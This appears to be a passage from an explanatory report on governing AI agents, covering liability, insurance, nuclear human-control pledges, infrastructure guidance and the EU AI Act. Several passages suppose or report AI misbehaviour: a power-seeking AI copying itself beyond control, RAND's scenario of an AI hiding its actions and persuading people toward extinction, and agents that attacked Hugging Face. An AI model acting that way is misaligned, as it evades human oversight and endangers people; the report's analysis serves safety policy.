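Moving the problem may be an improvement when the danger is the more ordinary one of a single agent doing identifiable damage. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from the billions of numbers inside it, but other people can identify the factory that connected it, require training and insurance, and sue if something goes wrong.

Societies already rely on methods like these for people whose motives they can't check. Carlsmith gives the example of a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. His employer pays him for his work and doesn't let him use the company's bank account, and the law gives him further reasons not to steal, so the employer doesn't need to reform him. The arrangement would be less secure if Bob were a brilliant hacker, and the same is true of an AI. But most deployers are more like the ordinary Bob, and threats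 of fines and lawsuits work on them.

The pharmaceutical industry is an encouraging example. Drug companies compete hard and gain a lot by being first, but this has not led to a general race to the bottom on safety. Carlsmith suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have made even the lowest safety standards high enough. If AI safety depends on the least careful deployer, it needs rules that make such deployers more careful. Carlsmith adds that such mechanisms don't always work, and gives climate change as an example.

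Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. If liability made the factory pay for the outsiders' losses as well as its own, it would count all $220 million, and approval would be worth the money once the chance of ruin exceeded 0.014%, instead of 0.15%.

That holds only if the factory can pay. Suppose the whole company is worth $50 million. It can't lose more than that however much damage it does, so it will want approval only when the chance of ruin is above:

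$30,000 ÷ $50,000,000 = 0.06%

Between 0.014% and 0.06%, dropping approval still pays for the factory and still harms everybody else. Compulsory insurance could close this gap. At a 0.05% chance of ruin, an insurer would need to charge at least this much to cover the outsiders' losses:

0.0005 × $200,000,000 = $100,000 a month

If approval catches every ruinous error, the insurer can drop nearly all of that charge for a factory that keeps approval in place. The factory then spends $30,000 a month to save about $100,000, so its manager has a financial reason to keep approval even if he doesn't care about the river.

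However, the insurer has to know that the chance is roughly 0.05%, and it may have little evidence for estimating it when customers switch to a new model every few months. Insurers also depend on their customers not all having accidents at once. If 1,000 insured factories used the same faulty model and each caused $200 million of damage in the same week, the claims would come to $200 billion.

Lawsuits and insurance would not have done much for Yue, since she was already the one harmed by her mistake. Training would probably not have helped either, given her job. Better defaults might have helped. If agent software had read-only access until the user chose otherwise, that one decision by its makers would protect every user who never thought about permissions.

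Banks can provide a similar backstop. Suppose the 1,000 factories use ten banks, 100 factories to each, and every bank is supposed to enforce a payment limit. A bank has a 0.5% chance of failing to do so, independently of how careful its customers are. A factory's money is then exposed only if the factory has been reckless and its bank has failed as well:

chance of this at any one bank = 0.005 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.2%

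chance of this at one or more of the ten = 1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 2%

Without the banks, the chance that at least one factory was exposed was 99.3%. Safety in this example therefore no longer depends only on the least careful factory. Ten banks would also be far easier to inspect than a thousand factories. But a bank's limit covers only payments, and there may be no equivalent for an agent that deletes files or gives bad advice.

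### When one failure is too many

These remedies all allow for some failures. Courts act after the damage, insurers set prices by studying past accidents, and engineers improve defaults because someone has lost an inbox. Allowing failures is acceptable if each one is limited and people survive to learn from it.

Carlsmith contrasts a bridge collapse, which does limited damage, with the escape of an engineered virus from a laboratory, which becomes harder to contain as the virus spreads. He thinks a highly capable AI that was seeking power would be more like the virus, since it might copy itself and become harder to stop as it gained resources. He argues that a building holding a virus that could kill almost everyone should be able to survive a nuclear attack, though a bridge doesn't have to. The present record of high-security laboratories and nuclear plants doesn't make him confident that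 people can meet such a standard.

Suppose reforms to training, insurance and liability cut each deployer's chance of recklessness from 0.5% to 0.1%. Among 1,000 deployers, the average number of reckless ones falls from five to one. If each reckless deployer does a limited amount of damage, the average total falls by 80%, which would be a major success for a safety regulator.

Now suppose that a single reckless connection is enough to start something nobody can stop:

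chance of disaster before the reform = 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

chance of disaster after the reform = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same reform removes only about a third of the risk. Reducing the chance of disaster to 1% would require each deployer's chance of recklessness to be about 0.001%. Probably no training course or insurance policy would make ordinary businesses that reliable.

Liability also deters less here, because there may be no court left to hear the case, and a company that expects to be bankrupt or destroyed has no reason to worry about damages. Limiting what each deployer connects to such a system would not be enough, so people would have to limit how many deployers could use it, or not build it. Carlsmith expects this to get harder with time, because once a few organisations can build such systems, more will learn how unless somebody prevents it.

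Some people would also ignore the advice on purpose. In 2023 an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and gave it the mission of destroying humanity. It failed because the model behind it was too weak. A higher insurance premium might make a careless deployer more careful, but this developer chose a destructive goal deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that neither alignment nor tighter control of agents helps against malicious users, and want stronger defences for the systems and people such users might attack.

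The factory's purchasing agent in 2026 is much more like the bridge. At worst it can bankrupt its owner and poison a river, which would justify a lawsuit, but other factories could still learn from the failure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to classify. Unlike a bridge failure, their attack spread from one company's computers into another's, but it was clumsy enough for people to trace.

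## Rules on what an AI may be connected to

A careless deployer risks more by ignoring a law than by ignoring advice. By late 2026, governments had made some rules about what an AI may control and were drafting others. Several of the rules carry no penalty, and the strictest has not yet taken effect.

### Nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the statement.

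Most other nuclear-armed countries have made similar promises. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements from the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not from Israel or North Korea. The countries have not agreed on what human control means, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce it. Russia calls human control an important constraint but opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The phrases are vague, but keeping them out of agreements also means Russia does not have to meet them.

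In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, but Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision. Under the narrower wording, an AI could read the satellite data and report an incoming attack, as long as a person then decided whether to respond. NTI (2025), an American organisation that works on nuclear security, warns that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because AI can make the information that people rely on less reliable.

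Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000:

chance that an alarm is real = 0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

A president who knows only that the system detects 99% of attacks might well believe the alarm. A human would still have made the decision, as the promise requires.

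American law currently goes only a little further. Under Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, reproduced in the legislation database ETO AGORA, AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This is a statement of policy, not a ban with a penalty attached. According to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, where a false alarm could start. In May 2026 the Trump administration made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decision, but a later administration could drop it.

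Several members of Congress want to ban some uses of AI with nuclear weapons. Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026), proposed in March 2026, would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban in its draft of the defence act for 2027. The draft would forbid the military to use AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but AI could still select targets for the president to approve. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned using AI to choose targets.

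The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-November the two chambers had yet to agree on a joint text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In early December the final text was expected within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so some version will probably become law, but it may not include the nuclear ban.

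For now, the safeguards inside command systems probably matter more than any of these texts. According to RAND, they currently stop AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. Separately, RAND's 2025 report found no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction by nuclear war, in a passage that The Sociable quotes. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the RAND project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive, because humans are so numerous and widely scattered. That would be true without any safeguards, but it is a very low standard of safety, so the finding about safeguards is the one that matters for restricting access.

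Vermeer's team identified four things that an AI would need to wipe out humanity:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as the means of launching missiles or making chemicals
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met all four requirements. Keeping it away from the physical systems would therefore be enough to stop it, even if it met the other three. But the requirements are not fully independent, because an AI that can persuade people might use that ability to gain control of the physical systems.

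RAND warned about governments bringing AI into the "decision chain". This could happen gradually, starting with a program that summarises radar reports. A ban on AI launch decisions would not prevent that first step, but a rule that also covered "informing" the decision might.

Vermeer also recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures have an advantage over rules about AI because they would work just as well against a human who wanted to misuse the same things.

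### Power stations and waterworks

Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment, such as the controllers that open valves in a waterworks. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the American cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises the owners and operators of such equipment, and covers AI agents as well as language models and other machine learning.

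The agencies first tell operators to ask whether they need AI at all, or whether an established technology would do. They say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, partly because they sometimes produce plausible but false information. Operators should also limit how far any AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. If an AI adjusts the chlorine in a town's water every ten seconds and an engineer checks the readings every five minutes, the AI can make 30 adjustments between checks.

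Much of the agencies' advice is about how to connect the AI. They prefer that the plant send data to the AI without giving it lasting access to the plant's systems. For example, a waterworks could send its pump readings to an AI in the office through a link that carries data only one way. The AI could then warn an engineer that a pump was about to fail, but it could not switch the pump off. This is a form of least privilege, and it is stronger than a password because the AI could not get around it by stealing one. The AI could still influence the plant through the engineer, who might follow its advice without checking.

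Operators should also be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails. The agencies worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the skills needed to do this. A manual backup is of little use if no one on staff knows how to run the plant by hand. Regular drills would help, though managers may consider them too expensive when the AI already does the work.

An operator can also acquire an AI unintentionally, because some industrial devices now come with AI built in. The AI may need an internet connection to work, which means the manufacturer has decided what it is connected to, and the operator may not know. The agencies therefore advise operators to make suppliers disclose such features in their contracts and to insist on being able to turn them off. A large electricity company can probably get those terms, but a small town buying two pumps may have to accept what the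 supplier offers.

The guidance has an obvious weakness, which the agencies state themselves, in that all of it is voluntary. An operator who connects a language model directly to the valves breaks no rule by ignoring the guidance, though other laws may still prevent the connection. The agencies note that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. Where an operator legally needs a safety certificate, failure to meet those standards could keep the AI out more effectively than the guidance.

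### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of this advice into law. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including use as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider, the Act's term for the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, must meet requirements on testing, documentation and design.

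Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. These requirements can't make someone read the thousandth recommendation as carefully as the first. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for infrastructure, where a second check could also prevent serious mistakes.

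Article 26 covers deployers. They have to follow the provider's instructions, give the job of oversight to people with the right training and authority, and keep the system's records for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must tell the provider and stop using it. A deployer who breaks these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion:

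maximum fine = 0.03 × €2,000,000,000 = €60 million

Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits.

A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. If a waterworks uses a general-purpose model, made for answering questions and writing documents, to shut off its pumps in an emergency, it has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The rule puts the duty on whoever made the dangerous connection, which the model's developer may not know about.

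The scope of the infrastructure category is not entirely clear. The Act's preamble describes these safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. An AI that runs the pumps is at least as dangerous, but a lawyer could argue that it is part of normal operation and therefore not a safety component. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover AI used in nuclear weapons.

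None of the high-risk duties applied in late 2026. The duties for the listed uses, including infrastructure, were due to start that August, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, they moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so an operator who wants to avoid the paperwork has some reason to buy early.

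The EU AI Act has no special rule for AI agents that can spend from a company's bank account. An agent that buys wire for a paperclip factory is not on the Act's high-risk list, even if it can spend £20 million. If the factory also uses the agent to screen job applicants, that use counts as high-risk, because the list includes recruitment. This makes sense for a law that is largely about safety and people's rights.

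### Who pays when an agent does damage

Where no rule forbids a connection, the law can still hold someone liable for resulting harm. No general statute divides that liability between developer and deployer. Courts mostly use older law on negligence, contracts and defective products.

The deployer is usually the easier one to sue. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars because he had relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from a chatbot on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot only gave information, but it would be strange to hold a company responsible for that and not for what its agent does with a customer's money.

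Under a 2025 California statute, Assembly Bill 316, someone who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute took effect in January 2026. If a factory's AI agent orders the wrong chemical and it ends up in the river, neither the factory nor the agent's developer can use the agent's autonomy as a defence. Each can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that the other was more at fault, and the court decides how much each should pay.

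California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face is unlikely to settle that question, because OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer.

Between the two companies, the contract often matters more than the statute. Software suppliers commonly limit what a customer can recover from them. Suppose the agent's mistake costs the factory $500,000, and the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of $20,000:

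loss that stays with the factory = $500,000 − $20,000 = $480,000

This gives the factory a strong reason to set a spending limit, but gives the developer little reason to make its agent better at noticing absurd orders. The people living beside the river never signed the contract, so they can sue either company.

The EU's Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people harmed by an AI to sue whoever made it. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries have to apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury and damage to private property. If a factory's AI purchasing agent goes wrong, the most likely results are lost profits for a supplier and losses for the factory itself, and the directive covers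 neither. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

### How many people hold the resource

The number of people or organisations that hold a resource has a large effect on how easily anyone can restrict it.

| Resource | Who holds it | Main rules in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries | Political promises and a US statement of policy | AI that advises or chooses targets |
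| Other autonomous weapons | Many armed forces | National policies, with international rules due by 2028 | No binding treaty |
| Power and water systems | Their operators | Voluntary guidance, with EU duties from December 2027 | Little that binds operators yet |
| Bank and email accounts | Most adults and businesses | Liability after the damage | No check before an AI gets access |

Talks on autonomous weapons show that rules are harder to agree on when more countries are involved. In November 2026 the 128 members of a UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and every decision needed all members to agree. After some countries objected to the word "negotiate", the members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, according to Banner & Backbone's *No Binding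 Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*.

If each country independently had a 2% chance of blocking a rule:

chance that at least one of nine countries blocks it = 1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%

chance that at least one of 128 countries blocks it = 1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 92%

The countries with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from a ban, and they might block it even in a much smaller meeting. Involving fewer countries also doesn't make a rule enforceable. The nuclear promises have no inspectors or court, yet nuclear weapons are probably the resource best protected from AI. The countries that hold them had already spent decades trying to prevent an unauthorised launch, for reasons unrelated to AI.

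A developer that runs a model on its own servers can set conditions for every customer, so one company's rule can cover thousands of deployers. But a powerful customer can resist those conditions. As Liang reports, in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company.

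A downloadable model is harder to control, because anyone with a suitable computer can run it without the developer's help. Suppose a man in Lyon downloads one, gives it the passwords to his own email and bank accounts, and tells it to make him rich. The AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to purely personal use. The Product Liability Directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so there may be no manufacturer to sue under it. If the agent defrauds somebody, the man can be prosecuted or sued under ordinary law, but only after the harm is done and if the police or the victim can work out whose agent it was.

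The bank is better placed to act beforehand, since it can limit payments without knowing who or what is making them. It could also set a lower limit for AI agents than for people, but it would have to tell them apart, which is hard when an agent logs in with the man's password.
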